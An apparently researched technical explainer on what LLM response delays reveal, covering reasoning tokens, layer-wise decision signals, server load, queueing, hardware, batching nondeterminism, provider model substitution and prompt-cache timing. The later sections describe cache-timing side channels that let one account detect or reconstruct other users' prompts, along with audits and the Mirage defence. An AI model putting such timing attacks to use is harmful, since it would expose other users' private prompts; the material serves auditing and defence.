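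Tokens are a better measure than seconds here because the time also depends on the machine, the server's load and the connection, none of which changes the number of tokens in a given chain of thought.

Prompt length can still distort the comparison, since people take longer to read a longer question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses questions about finding the best explanation for something, and their length correlated strongly with people's response times (r = 0.669). The researchers therefore removed the effect of length from both the response times and the token counts before comparing them. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation between the two was still highly significant.

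Several researchers objected to the original comparison. One asked in the title of a reply whether "thinking traces" are a cognitive cost or "performative scaffolding", meaning text that resembles reasoning but doesn't help produce the answer. De Varda replied to another critic that the traces don't have to describe the model's reasoning accurately to account for the effort of human thinking. That may be right, but it limits what the token count can show, because some of the tokens in a long chain of thought may have contributed nothing to the answer.

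*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a follow-up study, found that changing a model's reasoning budget didn't change how closely its token counts corresponded to human effort. It calls the token count a coarse measure of computation and suggests the number of layers a model needs for each token might be a better one.

### Reading the layers

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine what happens inside a forward pass. In one method, the logit lens, they take the step that normally turns the last layer's output into token probabilities and apply it to each earlier layer's output. This shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

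Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used this method on questions that tempt people towards a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, people may think of Chicago before Springfield. At each layer, the researchers calculated

d = log p(correct answer) − log p(tempting answer)

which is positive when the layer favours the correct answer. From these values they derived two measures. "Time to decision" is the layer from which d stays at or above zero until the end. If the model never settles on the correct answer, the measure equals the total number of layers. "Change of mind" measures how strongly the model favoured the tempting answer before moving away from it. If m is the lowest value of d at any layer and m is negative, then

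change of mind = min(0, d at the last layer) − m

If m isn't negative, the change of mind is zero.

Suppose d falls to −2 at layer 18 of a 32-layer model, becomes positive at layer 25 and stays positive, ending at +1. The time to decision is 25 layers and the change of mind is 2. For another question, d might be positive at every layer, so the time to decision is 1 and the change of mind is 0. The model still runs all 32 layers for both questions. If the prompts have the same length and each prefill takes 20 ms, timing them will not reveal the difference between the two questions.

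The text experiments covered 18 language models, from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, except that change of mind didn't follow this pattern for logic puzzles or questions about gender stereotypes. On the questions about capitals, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one later. Throughout their layers, GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the correct one.

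Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. Measures of how the probabilities changed from layer to layer improved predictions of human accuracy, response times and other signs of effort, such as how people typed or moved the mouse, compared with using only the last layer's output. This shows that a forward pass contains information about difficulty that its duration doesn't, but not that models and people process the questions in the same way.

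The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent words in roughly the same form as the last layer, which may not be true. The researchers repeated the analysis with a version that corrects for this, where one was available for their models, and got similar results.

Kirin trained a simple classifier to predict whether Ouro's answer would be right, based on the model's internal states during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. He used only responses that hadn't stated an answer by then. Given one response that turned out right and one that turned out wrong, the classifier ranked the right one higher 75.8% of the time. Ranking them by token probabilities was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Differences in question difficulty may explain some of the classifier's accuracy, but when both responses were to the same question, it still ranked the right one higher 74% of the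 time.

Ouro used four loops for every token, so none of this information could have come from the time per token. But much of it may have been in the text, because a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. The result comes from one small model and one kind of logic puzzle.

### How users interpret the wait

Users see only the delay, and many take it as a sign of thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* by controlling the time to first token. They randomly assigned 240 people doing writing tasks or asking for advice to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each response from GPT-4o. The server requested each response immediately but held it back until the assigned time had passed. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

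People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the responses less useful than the 9-second group did, at 6.19 against 6.44. These differences are small, and the delay did not significantly affect trust or how many prompts people sent.

The same model produced all the responses, and the longer delays came from a timer in the researchers' software. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 63 said it made little or no difference to them. 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing, and some said it made them expect a better answer. Others suspected a poor connection or an inefficient model, especially after the longest waits.

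## How much of the delay comes from the servers and not the model?

The servers can account for anything from a small part of the delay to nearly all of it, depending mainly on how busy they are. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi sent 4,096-token prompts to Llama 3.1 8B on a single NVIDIA L4 GPU. The median TTFT was 0.52 seconds when vLLM received 0.72 requests a second, and 45.5 seconds when it received 1.68, which was more than the server could handle. The model, chip and prompt length stayed the same, so the extra 45 seconds came from the heavier load.

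Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026) gives a less extreme example, though its figures are a vendor's round numbers rather than measurements. The TTFT is about 350 ms, of which queueing takes 120 ms, tokenization 10 ms, prefill 180 ms and the network 40 ms, so almost half of the delay arises outside the model.

### Chips, connections and number formats

Some chips process the same prompt much faster than others. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) timed Llama 2 7B on four NVIDIA chips, one request at a time.

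| Chip | Typical use | Prefill of 100 tokens | One decoded token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 3.0 ms | 9.6 ms |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming computers | 9.2 ms | 17 ms |
| Thor | Robots and vehicles | 12 ms | 59 ms |
| A10G | Cheaper cloud servers | 24 ms | 33 ms |

Prefill took eight times as long on the A10G as on the H100. On Thor, prefill took half as long as on the A10G, but each decoded token took 1.8 times as long. Moving a model from an A10G to Thor would therefore shorten TTFT if the model answered directly, but could lengthen it if the model wrote hidden reasoning tokens first.

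Users can't see which chip handled their request, but they can get a weak clue by comparing TTFT with the speed of the text that follows. A smaller model would normally improve both, while a different chip can improve one and worsen the other. Changes in how the server schedules its work can also improve one and worsen the other.

When a model is too large for one chip, providers split each layer's calculations among several. The chips work in parallel, which shortens prefill, but they must keep exchanging results, and a slow connection can cancel the gain. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B across two small Spark computers, which exchanged results 64 times while processing a prompt. Replacing the standard network protocol, TCP, with one that gives each computer direct access to the other's memory cut TTFT by 231 to 246 ms,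 leaving it at 28% to 40% of its earlier value. A single Spark's throughput changed by about 1% between the two rounds of tests, so the faster connection probably explains most of the improvement.

Providers can also use fewer bits for each number, which usually makes prefill faster, though by less than the reduction in bits would suggest. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) found that 8-bit arithmetic didn't reach its theoretical doubling of speed over 16-bit arithmetic on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Some steps still needed the higher precision, and converting between formats took time.

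The effect of the number format also depends on the software. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), Llama 3 70B had the same throughput with two 16-bit formats on one B200 GPU, but on eight GPUs one format was 38% faster. The chip handles both formats equally fast, so the researchers attribute the gap to a less efficient software path. Their figures are for tokens per second, so the gap in TTFT could be different.

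### Sharing the GPU with other requests

Servers rarely process requests one at a time. With continuous batching, each step of GPU work covers tokens from many requests, and new requests join as others finish. *Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) approximates the length of a step as

step time ≈ decode work + prefill work + overhead

Every request in a step waits for the whole step to finish, so a long prompt delays other people's tokens even when nobody is waiting in a queue. Suppose the 500-token prompt from the earlier example, which takes 20 ms by itself, shares a step with 7,500 tokens from someone else's document. The step would take about 320 ms, and the user with the short prompt would wait 16 times as long.

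Chunked prefill limits this by dividing long prompts into pieces processed over several steps. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per step, an 8,192-token prompt needs at least four steps. On a quiet server, chunking slightly delays the long prompt's first token, because each piece shares its step with other work. On a busy server, it can make that token arrive sooner, because the GPU gets through more requests and the queue becomes shorter. When Anwar and Keshvadi turned chunking on in vLLM, the median TTFT for 8,192-token prompts fell by a factor of 16.8. They used an old version of vLLM that left chunking off for their setup. Newer versions turn it on wherever possible, so upgrading the software could change TTFT this much without changing the model.

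Some server changes shorten the time per output token but lengthen TTFT. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) tested changes to a serving engine with 64 sessions running at once. One version cut the median time per output token from 0.99 to 0.43 seconds but raised the median TTFT from 1.95 to 3.44 seconds, because new prompts waited longer for a place in a step. Packing several prompts together then reduced TTFT to 0.94 seconds. Under another setting, the unmodified engine had a median TTFT of 1.48 seconds instead of 1.95, and the researchers couldn't explain why, even with full access to the machine.

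Outside users have much less information. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a time to first token of 0.35 seconds for one request on B300 GPUs and 4.25 seconds for 64 simultaneous requests on B200 GPUs, both for DeepSeek V4 Pro with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Because the chip and the load both changed, we can't tell from these two numbers how much each contributed. A user who sees a service slow down by a similar factor doesn't even know whether the chip, the load or both changed.

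Some providers use separate machines for prefill and decode, so that long prompts don't interrupt answers already in progress. In the arrangement *Fairway* (2026) describes, the prefill machine computes the first token and then sends the KV cache to a decode machine. This transfer doesn't affect TTFT when the model answers directly, because it comes after the first token, but it adds to the wait for the answer when the model reasons first.

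Running prefill and decode on separate machines keeps decode work from delaying new prompts, but a burst of long prompts can still overload the prefill machines. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) presents a system that can instead send a prompt to a decode machine, which processes it in chunks. Two identical requests could then be processed on different kinds of machine, and the user would see only that one answer started later than the other.

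### Waiting in the queue

*Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) models queueing with a standard result for a single server that handles requests one at a time in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random,

average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the average number of requests that arrive per second, S is the time the server needs for one request, and E[S²] is the average of S squared. Utilization, ρ, is the share of time the server is busy, and equals λ times the average of S.

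Suppose every request takes exactly 100 ms. At 50% utilization, five requests arrive per second and the average wait is 50 ms. At 90%, nine arrive per second and the average wait is 450 ms, so 1.8 times the traffic makes the wait nine times as long. If the 100 ms is all prefill, the average TTFT, excluding network time, rises from 150 to 550 ms, though the model takes no longer to process any prompt.

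Waits grow this quickly because requests arrive at random and sometimes come in clusters. A server idle half the time can clear a cluster quickly, but a server idle only 10% of the time often receives another cluster before it has finished the first.

The wait is even longer when some requests take more time than others. The last column of the table shows the wait when nine in ten requests take 50 ms and one in ten takes 550 ms, which leaves the average at 100 ms.

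| Utilization | Average wait if every request takes 100 ms | Average wait if requests take 50 or 550 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 ms | 163 ms |
| 70% | 117 ms | 379 ms |
| 80% | 200 ms | 650 ms |
| 90% | 450 ms | 1,463 ms |
| 95% | 950 ms | 3,088 ms |

The formula simplifies real servers, which process many requests together. In *Mind the Delay*'s model, requests wait less time for admission when the server runs more of them at once, but each request then gets a smaller share of the GPU and runs more slowly.

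Above 100% utilization there is no stable average, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. Anwar and Keshvadi estimate that if a server completes a fraction δ fewer requests than arrive, a request halfway through a test of length T waits about

δ / (1 − δ) × T / 2

In one comparison, vLLM completed 4.4% fewer requests than SGLang. Over a ten-minute test, the formula gives a wait of 13.8 seconds, close to vLLM's measured median TTFT of 13.9 seconds. Across seven runs, the predictions were 1.6 times too high on average, but the formula still shows why a small difference in capacity can look like a large difference in speed. A 20-minute test of the same servers would give a wait about twice as long.

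Servers differ in the order in which they admit requests. In that study, vLLM admitted requests in order of arrival, while the version of SGLang tested first admitted the request with the most tokens already in its cache. With SGLang's policy, a prompt that shares its opening with earlier ones can spend less time in the queue as well as in prefill.

Some providers also sell faster service. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, compared OpenAI's default and priority tiers over three days in September 2025. For GPT-4o, priority processing cut the average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds. It also reduced the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, from 26% to 16%. The times cover complete responses of up to 512 tokens, so they don't show how much of the reduction came before the first token. Customers also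 don't know how many others are paying for priority over them.

### Where the request goes

A provider with data centres in several regions can send a request to any of them. Sending a European user's request to America adds about 56 ms of network time, on Verizon's figures. But if the European server were at 90% utilization and the American one at 50%, the average wait in the example with equal requests would be 400 ms shorter in America, so the more distant server would start answering sooner on average.

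Users can measure the round trip to the address they connect to, but that address often belongs to a gateway near them. According to Cisco, the gateway or a router behind it chooses the region and the group of machines, and the request may then move again within the data centre if the first machine is full. A ping to the gateway doesn't show any of this routing. Any safety check that must finish before the answer starts also adds to TTFT, and an outside user can't separate it from the other delays.

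Bian and colleagues also sent requests to Llama 3.1 70B from three American states. The coefficient of variation in response time was 135% from Wisconsin, 106% from Utah and 43% from South Carolina. Distance alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, because round trips within North America take only tens of milliseconds. The requests may have reached different servers or waited in different queues.

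### Why the same request takes different times

Delays have long right tails because each request needs some minimum processing time but can wait almost indefinitely. The server can start most requests soon after they arrive, but a few have to wait behind a long prompt or a burst of other requests. In Anwar and Keshvadi's test at 0.72 requests a second, vLLM's median TTFT was 0.52 seconds and its 95th percentile was 12.5 seconds, 24 times as long. The long delays affected all kinds of requests in the workload, which suggests that a long prefill held up whichever request arrived during it.

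The mean can mislead when there is such a tail. If 19 requests take 0.5 seconds and one takes 12.5, the mean is 1.1 seconds, more than twice the typical delay. A slow server can also have a short tail. At 1.68 requests a second, the 95th percentile was only 1.7 times the median because almost every request had a long wait.

Chance matters most when a server is close to its limit. At 1.2 requests a second, three runs with the same settings but different random arrival times gave vLLM median TTFTs of 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds. A tester who ran each of two prompts once under these conditions could find a threefold difference that the prompts did not cause.

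Load also varies by time of day and day of the week. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, recorded traffic to open models through a Chinese service that connects customers to many providers. Requests were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (2026) cites a similar pattern elsewhere, with more use during working hours and on weekdays, but notes that the cycle may be flatter for a service with customers in many time zones. If someone timed easy questions in the morning and hard ones in the afternoon, the extra delay from load could look like an effect of difficulty.

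A user who sends the same request repeatedly can see the delay change but cannot tell why. Bian and colleagues did this once an hour for five days in July 2025. Response times for Llama 3.1 405B, served by the company Together AI, ranged from 6.50 to 449.89 seconds. On one of those days, it responded faster than the 70-billion-parameter version, which Together AI also served. Response times for Gemini 1.5 Pro varied much less, with a coefficient of variation under 4%.

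*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, December 2024) measured how closely the time to generate a response followed its number of tokens. The correlation was at least 0.987 for four open models on a local machine, where 1 is a perfect straight line, and 0.370 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Squaring these values shows that the number of tokens accounted for at least 97% of the variation in time on the local machine, but only about 14% through the API.

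This was the total generation time, not TTFT. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the causes might include network congestion, other users' requests, and optimizations such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. The lengths of the answers could matter too, since a narrower range of lengths lowers a correlation even if the noise stays the same. The researchers' other measurements do point towards the servers. Apart from outliers, network delay varied by about 30%, while GPT-4o's time per token could vary by more than a factor of two.

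### Load can change the answer too

Load can affect the answer as well as the timing. Even at temperature zero, where the model always selects the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

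Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition would change between runs. In 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab proposed that GPU software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes their conclusion that varying load is the primary reason almost all language model services give inconsistent answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that a forward pass can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins. No text passes from one user's request to another's.

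The differences in the scores are tiny, so they usually matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes a test in which a thousand answers to the same prompt agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued one way and 8 the other. A change in the first token is therefore probably uncommon.

For a reasoning model, the divergence could happen in the hidden reasoning and make it longer or shorter. Load could then change the time to the first answer token in two ways, by making the request wait and by changing how many reasoning tokens the model writes. A longer delay would reflect more computation in that case, but it wouldn't show that the question was harder.

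Providers can prevent batch-dependent answers by using GPU software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this slows the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software and throughput fell by 56%. One such request could therefore delay other customers' answers.

Besides batching, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) mentions SGLang's prompt cache as a source of such differences, because reusing earlier work changes how many tokens the model processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) also cites a study in which switching the serving software changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

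### Is it still the same model?

Timings taken weeks or months apart may also differ because the model has changed. Many developers offer an alias, a name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. When a developer moves the alias to new weights, the same script starts timing a different model. A dated version name avoids this if the developer keeps it fixed, but the provider can still change the chips, number format or serving software without telling users. These changes could also affect longer comparisons, such as Epoch AI's timings of successive GPT models.

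For open models, TTFT also depends on the provider. Li and colleagues found that it varied widely between providers of the same model, and that the developer's own service wasn't always the fastest. They list ways a provider might change a model without renaming it: using fewer bits per number, fine-tuning it, rewriting prompts, changing the default sampling settings, or sending some requests to a related model. They didn't test how often this happens. Several of them work for the company whose service supplied the data. That company sells routing between providers, so it has an interest in showing that providers differ.

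The same study compared TTFT in each model's first week of availability with TTFT in the last week of data, and found that it fell for several models. The researchers think providers improved their systems after launch. This seems plausible, but changes in load or prompt length could also explain the drop.

Timing can suggest that a provider has switched models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) sends the same prompt repeatedly within a short period and looks for a high coefficient of variation in the delays or two separate clusters. If half the requests went to a model that took 200 ms and half to one that took 600 ms, the mean would be 400 ms and the coefficient of variation 50%. But a queue that forms during the test, or a service that alternates between two data centres, could produce a similar pattern, so the researchers treat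 latency as supporting evidence, not proof.

Tests of what the model writes are more informative, but they have limits too. One such test compares the model's benchmark score with the published one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this can miss a quantized version of the model, which stores numbers in fewer bits, because its score is often close to the original's. The substitution is even harder to detect if the provider makes it for only some requests or doesn't disclose its sampling settings.

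*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead uses a statistical test to compare a service's responses with those from a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores each response from the service and ranks it among the trusted copy's responses to the same prompt. If both use the same model and settings, the service's response is equally likely to take any rank. If its responses cluster near the top or bottom over many prompts, the model or its settings differ. In an experiment with Gemma 2 9B, a 4-bit version replaced the original for a varying share of requests. The test detected the substitution more reliably than earlier methods, although small shares were harder to detect.

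A positive result shows that the service's responses differ from the trusted copy's by more than chance would explain. It doesn't show whether the cause is the weights, the number format, hidden instructions or the sampling settings. A negative result means only that the test found no difference with those prompts and that number of responses, so it can't prove the weights are identical.

The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can't obtain if the model is closed. They can save responses from the service and compare them with later ones. This may reveal that something has changed, but not whether the original model was the one the provider advertised. A single different answer isn't enough to show that something other than load has changed, because a change in load can alter an answer even at temperature zero.

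## Can the delay show that a cache was used or that the model reasoned out of sight?

The delay can often show either one, if someone compares enough requests. A cache hit removes most of prefill, and hidden reasoning adds hundreds or thousands of decode steps, so either can change the time to first token far more than the wording of a prompt does. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a 5,000-token prompt takes about 216 ms to process without a cache. If the server has already cached the first 4,750 tokens, the remaining 250 take about 12 ms.

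### When a repeated prompt hits the cache

A cache match has to start at the first token. Real services also require a minimum length, which OpenAI sets at 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models.

A long prompt can miss the cache even if it is identical to an earlier one, because cached entries expire and are stored on individual machines. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that the second request must reach the same machine as the first to use the cached data. A hit can reduce latency by up to 80% for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*.

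### The Stanford audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this saving at 17 companies that sell access to models. They tested from California in September and early October 2024, when few providers said whether they cached prompts or who shared the cache.

Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. Two such prompts almost never begin alike, so a new one was almost certain to miss the cache. To try for a cache hit, the researchers sent a prompt from one account, then a second prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. They limited the output to one token and timed the response.

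They began with an easier test, in which one account sent exactly the same prompt again after 25 earlier requests. If a provider showed caching, they ran the test with different endings, first within one account, then between members of the same organization, and finally between unrelated accounts.

Every comparison used 250 attempted hits and 250 misses, collected in random order so that a change in server load would affect both groups. A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then found the cut-off time at which the share of attempted hits that were faster exceeded the share of misses that were faster by the most. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if earlier requests had no effect on the timing. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and set a lower threshold when they ran several tests on the same service.

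"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found caching at 8 of the 17 providers it tested. At 7 of them, unrelated accounts shared a cache, so a fast response could reveal that another user had recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing found | Earlier requests needed | Average precision, client timing | Average precision, server timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
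| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All users | 25 | 0.80 | – |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 5 | 0.84 | – |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All users | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All users | 1 | – | 1.00 |
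| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organization | 1 | 0.84 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organization | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The last two rows help check the method, because Anthropic and OpenAI had documented exactly this level of sharing. But DeepSeek reported cache hits in its responses, and the timings of its hits and misses didn't differ significantly. The 9 providers without a detected difference may therefore include others that cached prompts.

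### Certain about the group, unsure about one request

Average precision measures how well the timings separate attempted hits from misses. Suppose every response faster than some cut-off is labelled a hit. Precision is the share of those labels that are right, and recall is the share of all attempted hits that are labelled as hits. Moving the cut-off from the fastest response to the slowest raises recall from 0 to 1, and average precision is the mean precision over that range of recall. With equal numbers of hits and misses, guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

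A service can have an average precision of only 0.8 and still produce a tiny p-value. For two groups of n timings each, with a largest gap of D between the two shares, the one-sided p-value is roughly

p ≈ e^(−nD²)

Suppose 45% of attempted hits arrive sooner than any miss, while the other 55% take as long as misses, perhaps because they reached a machine without the cached data. With n = 250 and D = 0.45, the p-value is about 10⁻²², so there is no reasonable doubt that the service caches prompts. The average precision is 0.80. A fast response must come from an attempted hit, but a slow one also has a 35% chance of coming from one (55 out of every 155 slow responses). More timings would shrink the p-value further but would not make any slow response easier to classify.

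Gu and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's embedding model 25 times in a row. On the server's clock, six responses took 32 to 39 ms, and the other 19 took 76 to 280 ms. The first fast response was the tenth. The researchers suggest that OpenAI sent requests at random to several machines with separate caches, which would also explain why the audit needed 25 earlier requests to detect caching in this model.

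Cache hits are harder to recognize when prompts are shorter. In tests on three services, average precision was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as the prompt length approached zero, but it showed no clear relationship with model size. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which proposes a defence against cache timing, lists model size among the factors that determine the strength of the signal, along with prefix length, load and hardware. Both findings could be right, since a commercial provider may run its larger models on more or faster chips, which could hide the effect of size.

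### How timing revealed that an embedding model reads left to right

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software compares these lists to find related documents. Some embedding models are encoders, in which every token attends to all the others. Others are decoder-only, like chat models, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. OpenAI hadn't published which design text-embedding-3-small used.

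When two prompts begin the same way but end differently, a server can reuse the keys and values for the shared beginning if the model is decoder-only, but not if it is an encoder, because in an encoder changing the end of a text changes the representations of the tokens at the beginning. The audit found that OpenAI's model answered faster when a prompt shared its first 95% with an earlier one but ended differently. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model was decoder-only if it was a transformer.

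The researchers also ruled out the simpler explanation that the server recognized a similar text and sent back a stored result without running the model, because the embedding changed when the text's ending did. When they repeated an identical prompt, most of the fast responses had the same embedding as one another, and it differed slightly from the usual one, by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each number. They hypothesize that the cache stored keys and values with fewer digits.

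Timing supports this claim about architecture because the experiment compared two designs that should produce different results. The lack of a speed-up in an embedding service would be weak evidence that it uses an encoder, because it might instead use a decoder-only model with caching turned off.

### What has changed since 2024

Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI stopped the sharing in its embedding service and now states that organizations never share a cache.

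*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the experiment in November and December 2025 with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected to these companies directly. Sharing reappeared when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials with each provider, so its customers looked like one organization. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

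Fahey also compared timing with the number of cached tokens that some services report. For repeated prefixes from the same OpenAI account, the reported counts showed caching, but the mean TTFT was 0.784 seconds after an attempted hit and 0.825 after a miss, which wasn't a significant difference. At Groq, hits were slower than misses, at 0.766 against 0.460 seconds, so it would have been wrong to take a faster response as a sign of a hit. Fahey doesn't explain why hits were slower, but the requests may have had to wait for the machine that held the cached data.

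*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mainly used reported counts of cached tokens. In its test, account A sends a new prompt, account B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. If the counts are zero, high, high and zero, the two accounts share a cache. If only A's repeat has a high count, the cache works but B can't use A's entries. Without such a repeat, a timing study can't distinguish separate caches from a cache that failed. On OpenRouter, *KeyPooling* found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings tested.

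Reported counts aren't a direct record of the computation either. OpenAI's count is the number of tokens billed at the cheaper rate, and the company says that qualifying for this rate doesn't guarantee that the server reuses the stored data or responds sooner.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also limited cache matches to certain boundaries, such as the end of a message or a point the developer has marked. In a July 2026 test posted on OpenAI's forum as *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), a user found that GPT-5.6 reused no cached tokens when two long prompts differed only at the end, although GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini reused the shared part. Someone who repeated the Stanford audit on GPT-5.6 with one long message per request might therefore find no prefix caching and wrongly conclude that the service had no cache or that the model wasn't decoder-only.

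### Hiding a cache hit

Providers can prevent customers from detecting each other's prompts by giving each one a separate cache, but the server then has to process shared text again for each customer. In Yan and Zhang's tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, separate caches raised the median time to first token for ordinary public prompts by 44% to 46%.

Their own system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and delays the response when someone seems to be probing it. To discover the next words of a private prompt, an attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening. Mirage counts how many new continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, it allows one at normal speed. If more follow quickly, it delays the first token until nearly the longest time a cache miss would take, and it delays every later token by the same amount. If it delayed only the first, the next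 few would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, one attack identified the next hidden token in 92.4% of cases without a defence and in 0.2% with Mirage. On Llama 3 8B, a legitimate first request still took 150 ms, while the same request during an attack took 418 ms.

Mirage is a research prototype built on SGLang. If a provider used something similar, a slow first token would no longer show that the server had done a full prefill. The GPU would have reused the cache and finished early, and the rest of the wait would be artificial.

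### When a cache hit looks like something else

Caching can distort a study of something else. Suppose a tester puts the same 5,000-token instructions before an easy question and a hard one, and sends the easy question first. The server may reuse its work on the instructions for the hard question, whose answer would then start about 200 ms sooner, using the figures from the earlier example. Reversing the order would make the easy question look faster. Repeating each prompt ten times and taking the median doesn't help if nine of the ten requests hit the cache, because the median then mostly reflects the delay after a cache hit.

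In studies of reasoning effort, changing the effort level can itself add delay by preventing the server from reusing its cache. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, each effort level has its own cache on most Claude models, so changing the level during a session makes the server recompute the whole request. The newest models keep their cache by default when the level changes, if the customer uses an API key or a Claude subscription. OpenAI warns that changing the effort setting can alter hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, which also prevents a cache match.

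In the earlier coding-agent example, losing the cache would add roughly 14 seconds of prefill. Someone who switched from low to high effort and saw the delay grow by 14 seconds could easily attribute all of it to longer reasoning. Starting every prompt with different random text avoids accidental cache hits, and recording the reported number of cached tokens shows where hits occurred.

### How a delay exposed Gemini's hidden reasoning

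In 2025, Thought Eddies reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash took much longer to start responding than older Gemini models. In its test, six models each wrote a story about a robot five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 9.76 seconds on average to produce its first text, compared with 0.47 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The delay was consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.92 seconds. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, averaged 1.69 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.29, so a single slow response in this test would have been weak evidence of reasoning.

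He hadn't realized that Gemini 2.5 Flash was a reasoning model. The delay made him suspect hidden reasoning, but slow servers or a long queue for the new model could also have caused the delay. He then confirmed in Google's documentation that the model could think before answering and that users could turn this off. The average delay fell to 0.40 seconds with a thinking budget of zero, and to 0.43 seconds with the effort set to "none". Because he changed only this setting, the test gives much stronger evidence than the comparison between two models.

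In the same test, the first text arrived after 1.56 seconds with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens and after 1.57 seconds with a budget of 10,000. These times may not show how long the model reasoned. The code the writer shows for setting a budget also adds the thoughts to the stream, and his script would have stopped timing at the first thought. If he used that code for these runs, the times don't support his interpretation that the model itself determines how much it thinks.

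*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) shows the same effect at several effort levels. In one of its two scenarios, GPT-5's median time to first token on multiple-choice questions was 0.9 seconds at minimal effort, 5.3 at low, 9.4 at medium and 22.3 at high. The median for GPT-4.1, which has no effort setting, was 0.4 seconds.

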